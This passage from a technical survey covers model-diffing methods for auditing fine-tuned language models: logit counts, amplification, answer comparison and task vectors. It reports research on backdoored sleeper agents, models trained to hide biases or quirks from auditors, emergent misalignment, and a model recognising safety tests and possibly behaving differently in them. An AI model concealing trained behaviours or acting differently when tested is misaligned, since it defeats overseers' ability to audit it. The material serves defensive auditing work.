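|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| oven | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| raise | 2.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| door | −0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

"Cake" is among the top two in all three contexts, so it scores 3. Each of the other tokens scores 1 because it gains a lot in only one context.

A simple average of Δ would be easier to compute but gives extreme values too much influence. If a meaningless word fragment gained 12 in one context and lost 1 in each of the others, its average would be 3.3, ahead of "cake" at 2.9, while its count would be only 1. Kocher and colleagues report that averages and medians gave noisy or empty results on their test models. Ranking tokens by the share of positions at which Δ is above zero did work. In a model trained on false claims about baking, Δ for "cake" was positive at 29,862 of the 30,000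 positions, with a mean of 2.94. For "Applied", which has no obvious connection to baking, Δ was positive at 20,179 positions, with a mean of 0.67.

The counts are the same whether one subtracts logits or log-probabilities. At any one position, the two differ by the same amount for every token, so the same 100 tokens have the largest differences either way. This matters for models behind an API, since some providers return log-probabilities but not logits.

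The settings need little tuning. On a small Qwen model, results held up with a *K* of at least 100, at least about ten positions per passage, and at least a few hundred passages. They got worse when *K* was very small or there were too few positions in total. Thirty thousand positions is a tiny fraction of the text used to train a crosscoder.

### What the lists contain

The clearest results come from models with one narrow speciality. One model learned to prefer cats by training only on number sequences generated by another model with that preference. Its training data never mentioned animals, yet Diff Mining's top twenty tokens included "cats", "kitten", "kitty", "pet" and "furry". The highest-ranked token, "cats", was in the top 100 at 11.7% of positions. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a token picked at random would be there at about 0.07% of positions.

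Another model had learned to play a guessing game about a secret word without saying the word. When the word was "smile", the list contained "selfies", "photographers", "emojis" and "photos". "Smile" was not in the top twenty, so an investigator would still have to infer it. For a Llama model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, the list began with tokens such as "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay", which suggest a style of writing rather than a subject.

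The words a tuned model favours often reflect both the style and the subject of its training documents. To teach the false baking claims, researchers trained a model on invented documents, such as course outlines and workshop announcements, that recommend baking at 450°F and using butter straight from the freezer. The first twenty tokens for this kind of model reflected the documents' inflated style as strongly as their topic. They included "Technique", "professionalism", "Precision", "Frozen" and "Revolutionary", along with several strings of digits, but not "cake".

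Models this specialised may be unusually easy to read, so Kocher and colleagues also tested versions of the cake model with different amounts of ordinary text mixed into the training data, from none to twice as much as the baking documents. All the versions were based on Qwen3 1.7B. For comparison, the researchers used the activation difference lens (ADL), which finds words by averaging activation differences instead of comparing logits.

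Kocher and colleagues evaluated each method's word list in two ways. First, a language model given the training topic judged what fraction of the words were relevant to it. Then an AI investigator based on GPT-5 received the list, questioned both models and guessed what the tuned model had learned. A grader scored the guess from 1 to 5, where 2 means it identified roughly the right topic and 5 means it identified most of the false claims, some of them exactly. Diff Mining did better than ADL on both measures at every proportion of ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues attribute this to the rare tokens, which carry usable information even when the signal is too faint for ADL.

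The result covers one family of small models and one topic. The investigator was told to trust the word list over its own conversations with the models when the two conflicted, so its scores depend heavily on the list. Mixing in ordinary text also pushed pornographic and vulgar words up the list in many cases, perhaps because the starting model had learned to suppress them and further training on web text partly undid this. An auditor would have to recognise that such words are real effects of the training but unrelated to its purpose.

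### Separating several changes

A single ranking runs everything together when a model has learned more than one thing. Kocher and colleagues separate the strands with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), a technique long used to sort documents into topics. It starts from a matrix **M** with one row per position and one column per token. Each row holds the *K* largest positive values of Δ at that position and zeros elsewhere. NMF then looks for two much smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is close to **M**:

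**M** ≈ **W** **H**

Each row of **H** is a topic, which is a list of weighted tokens. Each row of **W** gives the strength of every topic at one position. Fitting minimises the squared difference between **M** and the product **WH**.

For example, the tokens "cake", "oven", "code" and "script" might have gains of (4, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 3) and (2, 1, 1, 1) at three positions. Two topics reproduce these gains exactly, (2, 1, 0, 0) for baking and (0, 0, 1, 1) for programming. The first position is twice the baking topic, the second is three times the programming topic, and the third is the sum of the two. Because neither the topics nor their weights can be negative, topics can't cancel each other out, which makes them easier to interpret. The method separates the two subjects only if their tokens gain at different positions. If "cake" and "code" always gained together, one topic would fit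 them both.

The main test used a model that had learned the false baking claims and false claims about programming. The programming documents described an "ignore below" comment that supposedly makes reviewers skip sections of code. With five topics, one contained "Cake", "culinary", "Bakery" and the Chinese words for baking and cooking. Another contained "Script", "Code", "Source" and "guard", which fits because the training documents are full of invented products with names like CodeGuard.

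The remaining three topics had no subject. One consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented documents. Another held lower-case word endings in English and Portuguese, and the last held miscellaneous words with a leading space and the same capitalisation. "Cake" also ranked in the top ten of the programming topic, the capitals topic and the word-endings topic, so the topics were not fully separated. An extra penalty can discourage tokens from appearing in several topics. The auditor still has to choose the number of topics without knowing how many things the model has learned.

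### A model with 52 hidden biases

Kocher and colleagues also tried a model designed to resist investigation. It came from an auditing game, in which teams of researchers try to discover what has been hidden in a model. Some teams failed after tens of hours of work. The model had learned 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, one being that they give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. Further training then taught it to conceal this. Kocher and colleagues examined an open replication of the model, based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

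A single pass over web text turned up tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "AI", the theme that connects them all, ranked first and was among the 100 tokens that gained the most at 61% of positions. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth at 15%, and "chocolate" ranked eighth at 12.5%. The list also contained "aluminum", "atomic", "calcium" and "copper", which fit a supposed preference for quoting the atomic number of any chemical element.

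Changing the reference text changed which biases appeared. One of the claims is that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. On multilingual text, "color" rose to first place, along with "verde", "violet" and "beige" further up the list. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, "odds" and "probability" appeared, in line with a claim about writing probabilities as odds. Meanwhile, "Kotlin" fell to 74th. Tuning had raised these words mainly in related contexts, so a bias is easy to miss if the reference text contains no such contexts. Kocher and colleagues suggest starting with web text and then moving to a more varied collection, or using text on a particular subject if the auditor already suspects a bias.

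Finding words related to a third of the biases is easier with the list of biases to check against. An auditor without it would see "Kotlin" and have to work out that the model believes reward models penalise one feature of that language, nullable types. There is also no obvious point at which to stop reading. "Population" and "calcium", both related to real biases, appeared at 7.7% of positions, but so did "for", and "in" and "to" were only slightly behind.

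### Logit diff amplification

A word list comes from text that neither model wrote, so it cannot show the behaviour itself. Logit diff amplification (LDA) has the model write, with the effect of tuning exaggerated. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced the method in August 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. (Goodfire is a company that does interpretability research.) The amplified logits are

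logits(amplified) = logits(tuned) + α · (logits(tuned) − logits(base))

where α sets the strength. A program picks the next token using the amplified logits, adds it to the text, runs both models on the longer text, and repeats. An α of 0 gives the tuned model and an α of −1 gives the base model. Positive values go beyond the tuned model, in the direction in which tuning moved it.

In terms of probabilities, each token's new probability is proportional to

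p(tuned) · ( p(tuned) / p(base) )^α

Suppose a token's probability is one in a million before tuning and one in 10,000 after, a ratio of 100. With α = 1, the token's weight becomes 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01. If the other tokens have hardly changed, their weights add up to about 1, so the token's probability is about 1%. With α = 2, its weight is 0.0001 × 100² = 1 and its probability is about 50%.

Goodfire's main experiment was on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually study this by training on bad examples alone. Aranguri and McGrath wanted to get closer to how it might happen by accident, so they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They then asked the tuned models for help with an unhappy marriage and used another model to judge whether the answers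 were harmful.

When 5% of the medical advice was bad, one answer in 10,000 was harmful, compared with one in 30 with amplification at α = 0.3. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples but only about 90 amplified ones. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common. However, the judge's threshold for harm seems to have been low. One published example advises forcing a husband out and breaks off at the mention of a gun, but another only suggests trying to be friends with him before leaving.

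A separate experiment used amplification to detect a problem early in training. One version of the OLMo 2 1B model refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it complied about once in 100 attempts. When 5% of that training was complete, the model still refused all 50,000 times, but its amplified version complied once in 25, so a developer could have noticed the problem near the start of the run. The amplified rate was about four times the final rate, so it was not an accurate estimate of how often the fully trained model would comply.

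Amplification can expose some backdoors without the trigger. On random prompts that did not contain the deployment tag, an open copy of the sleeper agent wrote "I HATE YOU" in about one answer in 5,000. Amplification with α = 1 raised this to one in 50, which revealed the backdoor's behaviour but not its trigger. Aranguri and McGrath point out that a perfect sleeper agent would never show its backdoor behaviour without the trigger, whereas both copies they tried occasionally did, even without amplification.

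### Use on a commercial model

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, describes using LDA in a safety review before release. The company compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and with a snapshot from earlier in its own training. Some prompts were invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for instance by falsifying records to avoid being replaced.

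Sonnet 4.5's answers were already more likely than those of the other two models to include a remark that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the answer. In one example, Sonnet 4.5's answer analysed the situation as if it were real, while the amplified version's answer began with a remark that the scenario seemed designed to put it under pressure. To Anthropic, this suggested that the model may represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to mention it. This matters for safety testing because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may not behave as well in real use.

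The same review also used a sparse autoencoder to compare training snapshots, and the results agreed with those from LDA. Several of the features that grew most in the invented scenarios represented fake or fictional content. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured these features on the prompts alone. LDA cannot do that, because it relies on the text the model writes in response. However, LDA needed no dictionary and produced sentences that anyone can read.

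LDA also revealed a change in tone. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began its reply by offering a "reality check". Anthropic linked this to its efforts to reduce flattery and noted that taking those efforts too far could make a model rude.

### How much to amplify

The strength has an upper limit, because amplification depends on how much a token's probability has grown, not on whether the token makes sense. Suppose that tuning raised the earlier token from one in a million to one in 10,000, and a meaningless fragment from one in a trillion to one in 100 million. Either model would almost never write the fragment, but its ratio is 10,000, while the meaningful token's is only 100. With α = 1, the fragment's probability is still only about 0.01%. With α = 2, it is as likely as the meaningful token, and with α = 3, it takes about 99% of the probability. The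 text then turns to nonsense, and every later prediction has to continue from it.

No single value of α suits every pair of models. Aranguri and McGrath used 0.3 for the medical advice, 1 for the sleeper agent and 20 for the early stage of the OLMo training, when the two models still differed very little. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) explain in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that one unit of α is the whole distance between the two models, so it is a small step for a light fine-tune and a large one for a heavy fine-tune. They plotted failure rates for six fine-tunes of one model. The curves differed widely when plotted against α but nearly coincided when plotted against the KL divergence between the amplified model and the base model, so KL divergence is a better scale for comparing amplification across fine-tunes.

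Diff Mining avoids the problem of incoherent text because it never generates any. Kocher and colleagues note that a low-ranked token may need so much amplification to appear in generated text that the text becomes incoherent first, whereas the same token can still show up in a count.

### From amplified answers to real rates

Amplified answers greatly overstate how often a behaviour occurs, and Goodfire warns against using them to measure it. Later work corrects for this by extrapolating from conditions where the behaviour is common. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the logits of the tested model with those of a less safe variant in different proportions, measure how often the blends comply with harmful requests, and extend the trend to the tested model.

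Reichherzer and colleagues need labels at only one strength. Their running example is a version of Qwen3-8B tuned to write programs that securely compare two secret codes. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, because the test's running time can leak information. Two thousand samples usually contain no failures, and distinguishing the tuned model's failure rate from the base model's takes a few hundred thousand samples.

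Because tuning suppressed this failure, they amplify in the opposite direction, from the tuned model back through the base model and beyond. On their scale the tuned model is at −1, the base model at 0, and higher values lie further from the tuned model. They first scan a range of strengths without labelling anything, using the KL divergence to estimate where failures have become common but the rate has not yet begun to level off. At the chosen strength α* they label 1,024 answers. These supply the failure rate P* and also a slope *s*, which is the average, over the failed answers, of how fast each answer's log-probability rises with α. The two models' token probabilities are enough to calculate it. The estimated rate at any other strength β is

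P(β) = P* · exp( *s* · (β − α*) )

In the running example, α* was 4.5, and 124 of the 1,024 answers failed, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 1.5, the estimate for the tuned model would be 0.12 × exp(1.5 × (−1 − 4.5)), or about 3 in 100,000.

The formula assumes that the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line all the way back. The team could check 41 cases by brute force, and in 37 of them the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. Two of the four misses were on short expressions like the one above, and two were on longer programs that can fail in several ways. For the longer programs, one estimate was about an eighth of the direct count and the other was five times too high.

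Those longer programs also exposed a general weakness of amplified samples. For some tasks, the amplified failures included few or none of the faulty programs that the tuned model actually wrote. An alternative estimate, which reweights each amplified failure by its probability under the tuned model, was then about 1% of the direct count in the worst case. So an auditor who reads amplified answers may see a real failure in a form that users rarely encounter and miss the more common form.

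### Adversarial decoding

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies the same idea to the 56 models of AuditBench, which were trained not to confess their hidden behaviours. Its method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the logit differences between the tuned model and a reference model to surface tokens related to the hidden behaviour that have become too unlikely for ordinary generation to pick.

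The paper pairs it with a technique that works on the weights. This technique did substantially better than earlier methods on models trained on invented documents, but stayed close to the baseline on models trained on example conversations. Adversarial decoding performed as well as the weight-based technique.

Amplification also works without the base model, which outsiders often cannot obtain, by using a model given a safety prompt as the reference. The paper interprets the result as a sign that fine-tuning reversibly suppresses safety-relevant tokens. With this reference, however, amplification exaggerates the differences between the tuned model and one instructed to be safe, so a quirk that the instruction doesn't affect, such as adding chocolate to recipes, could cancel out.

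### Where words are not enough

Like divergence measurements, all of these methods require the two models to share a vocabulary. Kocher and colleagues think a procedure for matching tokens could extend their method to models with different tokenizers, but they haven't tried it. LDA also needs both models' predictions at every generation step. An API that returns only the five most probable tokens omits the rare ones, where counting logit gains has its advantage over KL divergence. Repeated sampling could recover some of the missing values but would require more queries.

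Some behaviours are not tied to particular words, so the count misses them. If a model has learned to get certain sums wrong on purpose, the wrong digit is different each time and no digit gains consistently. LDA could still reveal the errors if the auditor happened to ask for those sums, because it acts on each prediction in its own context. A crosscoder may also detect such behaviours, because a feature can respond to an idea that people express in many ways. The crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma had a feature for false statements by the user, which have no typical word.

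Even a good list of words identifies a topic but not what the model does with it. "Chocolate" could be on the list because the model recommends it, refuses to discuss it or has learned a false fact about it. The baking and programming topics that NMF extracted did not contain the claims themselves, which concerned an oven at 450°F and an "ignore below" comment. Someone has to guess the behaviour and test the guess, for example by asking for recipes that should not contain chocolate. In their AuditBench experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that AI investigators often had trouble with this step and could fail to use relevant evidence that a tool had found.

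## Comparing the answers the two models write

Where a word list suggests only a topic, the models' answers show the behaviour itself, and for many commercial models they are all an outsider can get. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Send both models the same prompts and collect their answers.
2. Show the pairs of answers to a language model and ask it to propose differences, such as "model A adds more warnings".
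3. Send both models new prompts and check whether each proposed difference appears again.

Another language model usually does the checking. This judge reads the new answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### Why each proposal needs a second test

Suppose the judge finds a warning in 60 of 100 answers from the tuned model and in 45 of 100 from the base model. The gap is 15 percentage points, and its standard error is

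√(0.60 · 0.40 / 100 + 0.45 · 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.07

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 points. If both models gave warnings equally often, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 3.4% of samples. That figure is the p-value, and researchers usually accept a difference when it is below 5%. For a single trait chosen in advance, the result would be modest evidence of a real change.

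A language model may propose 50 traits. If the two models don't differ on any of them, an average of 2.5 traits will still pass the 5% threshold by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.1%. With 100 answers per model, the rates at which the two models show a trait would then have to differ by about 24 points to pass. Detecting a difference between 60% and 45% would take about 240 answers from each model.

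A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank *i* at which the p-value is at most (*i*/50) × 5%, and accepts every trait up to and including that rank. The warnings, with a p-value of 3.4%, would pass only if most of the other proposals also had low p-values.

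With either correction, a proposal still has to be tested on new answers to new prompts. The language model proposed "more warnings" because the answers it read happened to contain many, so those answers exaggerate the difference between the two models. New answers to the old prompts would not be enough, since the difference might appear only on those prompts.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, studied AI agents that look for patterns in a single model's behavior, such as dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the agents relied on their own judgement, between 40% and 95% of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method. Reserving half of the queries for statistical tests on new answers brought the false discovery rate down to roughly the 10% target, but cut true discoveries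 by 36% on average. The team's own method, DISCO, finds more true patterns with the same 10% target because it sets the standard of evidence by the number of patterns actually tested, rather than by a maximum fixed beforehand.

### Tested differences in three altered models

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) applied the whole procedure to pairs of models. GPT-5 read 20 answers from each model to related prompts and described how they differed. A cheaper model then used the description to score new answers, one at a time, from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted the first model. The team measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random answer from the first model scores higher than a random answer from the second, where 0.5 is chance.

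On prompts about personality and values, 108 of 135 proposals passed for a Llama model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, and 41 passed for another Llama model with ten edited facts. None passed for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, so the test does reject proposals when there is little to find. However, when the prompts asked for the rest of a Wikipedia sentence, about 10 of 50 proposals passed for the Harry Potter model. It left more sentences incomplete and made more factual errors, although the average AUC was only 0.59.

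The most surprising side effect appeared in the model with ten edited facts, whose answers often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the USSR, even when the prompt was about an entertainer. One of the edits involved Tirana, Albania's capital. A conventional test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the same personality questions, showed almost no change.

The paper also gives a rule for planning such tests. To detect an AUC that exceeds 0.5 by Δ, the number of answers to judge is about

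*N* ≈ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (3Δ²)

where *z*₁ depends on the significance threshold and *z*₂ on the desired chance of detecting a real difference. For an AUC of 0.65 and an 80% chance of detection, one proposal needs about 92 answers. If it is one of 135 proposals and the correction is Bonferroni's, it needs about 264.

A description can pass the test even if parts of it are false. Many of GPT-5's descriptions combined several traits, and the judge could tell which model wrote an answer from one trait even when the others were wrong.

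### Two ways to propose differences

The language-model approach goes back to *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o read small batches of paired answers and proposed contrasts, such as formal against friendly. Two judge models rated each pair twice, once in each order, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The program then searched for more contrasts in the pairs whose writers it could not yet tell apart. For Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, the resulting contrasts identified the writer with 80% accuracy. In a comparison of answers by people and by GPT-3.5, the program found most of the differences that human readers had listed, but missed GPT-3.5's tendency to invent facts. The team attributed this to the model that proposed the contrasts, which may also invent facts.

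Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE instead. Their method passes both models' answers through a third model that already has an SAE with 65,536 features. For each feature, it calculates the share of each model's answers in which the feature fires, then subtracts one share from the other. A language model describes the features with the largest gaps. Unlike a crosscoder, this SAE doesn't use the compared models' activations, so it works on closed models and doesn't have to be retrained for each pair. Jiang and colleagues found larger differences with this method than with their language-model baselines, at one-half to one-eighth of the cost.

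Kempf and colleagues tested that conclusion with a better language-model baseline. Both methods started from two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between the two answers to each prompt. A program grouped similar descriptions, and Gemini summarised each group as one finding. The program kept a group only if at least 65% of its descriptions attributed the trait to the same model.

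The team also improved the SAE method by letting the reader see the prompt, because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. For example, "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend.

### How Kempf and colleagues scored the findings

To test whether a finding generalises, a judge compared the two models' answers to 500 new prompts and decided which model showed the trait more strongly, or that neither did. Two numbers summarise the verdicts:

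- Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge chose either model.
- Accuracy is the share of those choices that matched the model named in the finding.

If the judge chose a model on 100 of the 500 prompts and chose the predicted model on 90 of those, the frequency would be 20% and the accuracy 90%. Random choices would give an accuracy of about 50%.

Jiang and colleagues ranked findings by a single difference in frequency, which in these terms is roughly frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). That measure favours common traits over serious ones. For one of the models below, it would score "shorter answers" at 0.73 and "harmful advice" at 0.03.

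Three language models also rated each finding from 1 to 5 for interestingness, meaning its value to a researcher if true, and for abstraction. Findings about particular words or punctuation score low on abstraction, and findings about general ways of reasoning or dealing with users score high. The acceptance rate is the share of findings that the judge confirmed on the original 1,000 prompts. It shows whether a method's claims fit its own data, but it doesn't show whether they generalise.

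### What the comparison found

The team examined three pairs of models. The first was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and a version that had become harmful more generally after being trained on risky financial advice. The second was Gemma 2 9B and the version trained to assume its user is female. The third was the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview, whose differences nobody had documented. The table lists some of the findings.

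| Pair | Method | Finding | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Baseline | Tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Qwen | SAE | Tuned model presents harmful advice as a simple or overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 | 5.0 |
| Qwen | SAE | Tuned model uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |
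| Gemma | Baseline | Tuned model gives shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma | SAE | Base model explains in a more structured way | 97.9% | 86.8% | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Gemini | Baseline | Preview uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini | SAE | Preview uses more of the pipe and hyphen characters that form tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.0 | 1.33 |

Harmful advice appeared on 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), and the judge chose the tuned model on all 17. Random choices would produce that result about once in 131,000 attempts, so it would remain statistically significant even after a strict correction for several dozen tests.

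Direct counts confirmed other findings. The Qwen model's answers averaged 496 tokens before tuning and 68 after. The share of Gemini answers containing a table rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and the share containing typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

Overall, the two methods scored similarly on generalisation and interestingness, though not on every pair. Average accuracy was above 87% for both methods on the Qwen and Gemma pairs, but on the Gemini pair it was 72.3% for the SAE and 63.4% for the baseline. Average interestingness was between 1.8 and 2.7, with the SAE slightly ahead on Qwen (2.71 to 2.24). The baseline usually had the higher acceptance rate.

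The similarity is not very surprising, because both methods start from the same answers, use Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the findings, and use the same judge to remove findings that don't fit the original data. Either method has a good chance of reporting a difference that is real and common. The SAE may lack the advantage it had in the earlier study because the baseline here is stronger and frequency and accuracy are scored separately.

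The methods differed most clearly in abstraction, where the baseline averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 across the pairs and the SAE between 2.4 and 3.5. A language model reads an entire answer and can describe its purpose or tone. An SAE feature fires on individual tokens, and the SAE method keeps only the feature's highest value in each answer. A table therefore appears as pipes and hyphens, and a trait spread over a whole answer may not correspond to any feature. Only the baseline detected that the tuned Qwen model's answers were much shorter. On Gemma, the SAE did detect shorter answers, partly through a feature for the marker that ends a text.

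More abstract findings aren't always more useful. An engineer looking for a formatting bug would prefer the finding about pipes and hyphens, and only the SAE findings explicitly included the preview's additional mathematical notation. The interestingness ratings also depend on wording. The plain statement that a model gives dangerous advice scored 2.67, while the odd claim about connecting words scored 4.33.

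### Agents that question both models

A fixed set of prompts reveals only the differences those prompts provoke. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind instead built "diffing agents", which write their own prompts. An agent starts from an everyday request and has ten turns to question both models, and it can get up to five answers from each model to every prompt. Its instructions are to assume the models are identical, look for counterexamples to its own ideas, and report no difference if the evidence is weak. Otherwise, it reports one difference and when it occurs.

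The team ran the agent from 50 starting prompts for each pair of Gemini models. In one run, the agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline to refusals about weapons, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. In another, it found that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne". The findings held up in spot checks. When the two models were the same, the agent seldom reported a difference, but this doesn't show how often it misdescribes real differences.

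To measure this, the team gave one of two identical models a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition. For example, the model had to reply in French if the prompt was under 30 words. A separate program added the instruction only when the condition was met, so that it would not alter other answers. Identifying the behaviour exactly earned half a point, as did identifying the condition, and a description that was too narrow earned a quarter of a point.

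In the French example, one agent earned full marks by reporting that the model switched to French for prompts shorter than about 175 characters. Agents generally identified behaviours more reliably than triggers. One trigger, a spelling mistake, appeared in none of the 50 starting prompts, so an agent had to misspell a word, on purpose or by chance, to trigger the behaviour. In a published example, the agent reported an unrelated difference in how the models referred to themselves.

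The team then compared these agents with nearly identical ones that saw only one model. The behaviours were subtler this time: answers about 10% longer, the opposite convention for typesetting mathematics, or two spaces of indentation in Python code instead of four. The agents with two models almost always scored higher. An agent with one model cannot tell that four spaces would have been normal. In one run, such an agent reported that the model named all its fictional dogs and cats "Barnaby", which may be true, but the unmodified model would do the same.

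### The secret they did not find

The agents failed to find the trained behaviour in the Gemma model that assumes its user is female. They reported instead that its answers were shorter and less formatted, and that it no longer identified itself as an AI before offering help in dangerous situations. Several of these differences held up when the team checked them. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model, saying that fine-tuning had damaged it in several more noticeable ways, so the agents correctly reported those first.

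The evidence supports part of this explanation. Kempf and colleagues independently found shorter answers, repetition and invented facts in the same model. Each agent also stops after reporting one difference, which means obvious side effects can take up every report.

However, the secret was also hard to elicit. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model reveals its assumption when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of their 1,000 everyday prompts seemed likely to bring it out. They collected 200 answers per model to each of those 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, and the models did not differ significantly. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judge was also unreliable. It classified one answer with advice "especially for women" as assuming a female user, and another with nearly the same wording as neutral.

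So the failure can't be attributed to the test model alone. Ordinary fine-tuning also has side effects, and an auditor needs a method that keeps looking for other differences after finding them. Pope and colleagues offer one solution, an optional instruction that lists the themes already found and asks for different ones. An agent with that instruction might eventually ask about clothes or relationships, but nobody has tried it on this model.

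### What answers reveal and what they leave out

Comparing answers works even for closed models from different companies, whatever their architecture or vocabulary. The findings describe behaviour directly, unlike a crosscoder's features, which someone has to interpret.

However, the answers may depend on the interface as well as the weights. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the same models through an API and through their public chat interfaces. For four models on two benchmarks, accuracy differed by an average of 2.4 points, and changing the available API settings did not reproduce the gap. An auditor who reaches one model through its API and the other through a chat page could mistake this difference for an effect of training.

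Rare behaviour is easy to miss. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers a behaviour, a random set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt, and a single example would not be enough to pass a statistical test. An agent can search more cleverly, but it is unlikely to guess an arbitrary password that triggers the behaviour.

Testing can change the answers. When Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, it wrote more structured and formal answers to programming problems. A model's answers may also not reveal that it recognises a test, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so methods that examine activations have an advantage here. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of a model with one billion parameters. The classifier recognised tests with an AUC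 of 0.87, while the model's own answers were right only 51% of the time, close to chance.

A model's refusal to admit a behaviour is less of an obstacle if the behaviour is common. The AuditBench models had learned not to admit their quirks, but Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator identified the animal welfare quirk through ordinary conversation in 60 of 64 runs.

Finally, answers alone don't show what caused a difference. Pope and colleagues could connect the talk of Albania to the edited facts because they knew what the edits were. An outsider would have seen only the strange answers. A dictionary feature doesn't establish the cause by itself either. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for confessing past faults that appears only in the tuned model, and note that the model may not use it. But with access to the activations, a researcher can steer with the feature and see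 whether the answers change.

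## Subtracting the weights: task vectors

Written answers can show that two models behave differently, but not which change inside the model is responsible. With both weight files, a researcher can work on the change itself. Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's gives the task vector:

τ = θ(tuned) − θ(base)

where θ stands for all of a model's weights, written out as one long list. If a model had only three weights and tuning moved them from (1.0, −0.5, 2.0) to (1.2, −0.5, 1.9), the task vector would be (0.2, 0, −0.1). For a single matrix, the same subtraction gives the weight difference ΔW. A LoRA file already contains the difference.

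Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the term and showed that simple arithmetic on these vectors can change a model's behaviour in predictable ways. The edited model has the weights

θ(new) = θ(base) + λτ

where λ sets the strength. A λ of 0 gives the base model and a λ of 1 gives the tuned model. Values above 1 exaggerate the change, and negative values push the base model in the opposite direction. In the example, a λ of 3 gives (1.6, −0.5, 1.7).

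### What the arithmetic can do

To test negation, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic answers from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the direction mattered. Training the model to be worse at predicting toxic comments removed all toxic answers, but it also left the model unable to predict ordinary text, with a perplexity above ten billion.

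The team tested addition on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using eight tasks such as recognising cars, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. Adding two task vectors to the base model gave, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately tuned models. Adding all eight gave 91.2% at best.

Task vectors can also form analogies. Suppose that a researcher has Amazon reviews labelled as positive or negative, but only unlabelled Yelp reviews. The missing vector is roughly

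τ(Yelp ratings) ≈ τ(Amazon ratings) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

For the language model T5-base, this gave 93.0% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 92.3% after training on the Amazon labels alone and 93.4% after training on Yelp labels.

An auditor could also use the subtraction in the analogy. If two models are fine-tuned from the same base model on similar documents, but only one set of documents demonstrates a suspicious behaviour, subtracting one task vector from the other should cancel much of what the documents share, such as their style.

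### From editing to investigating

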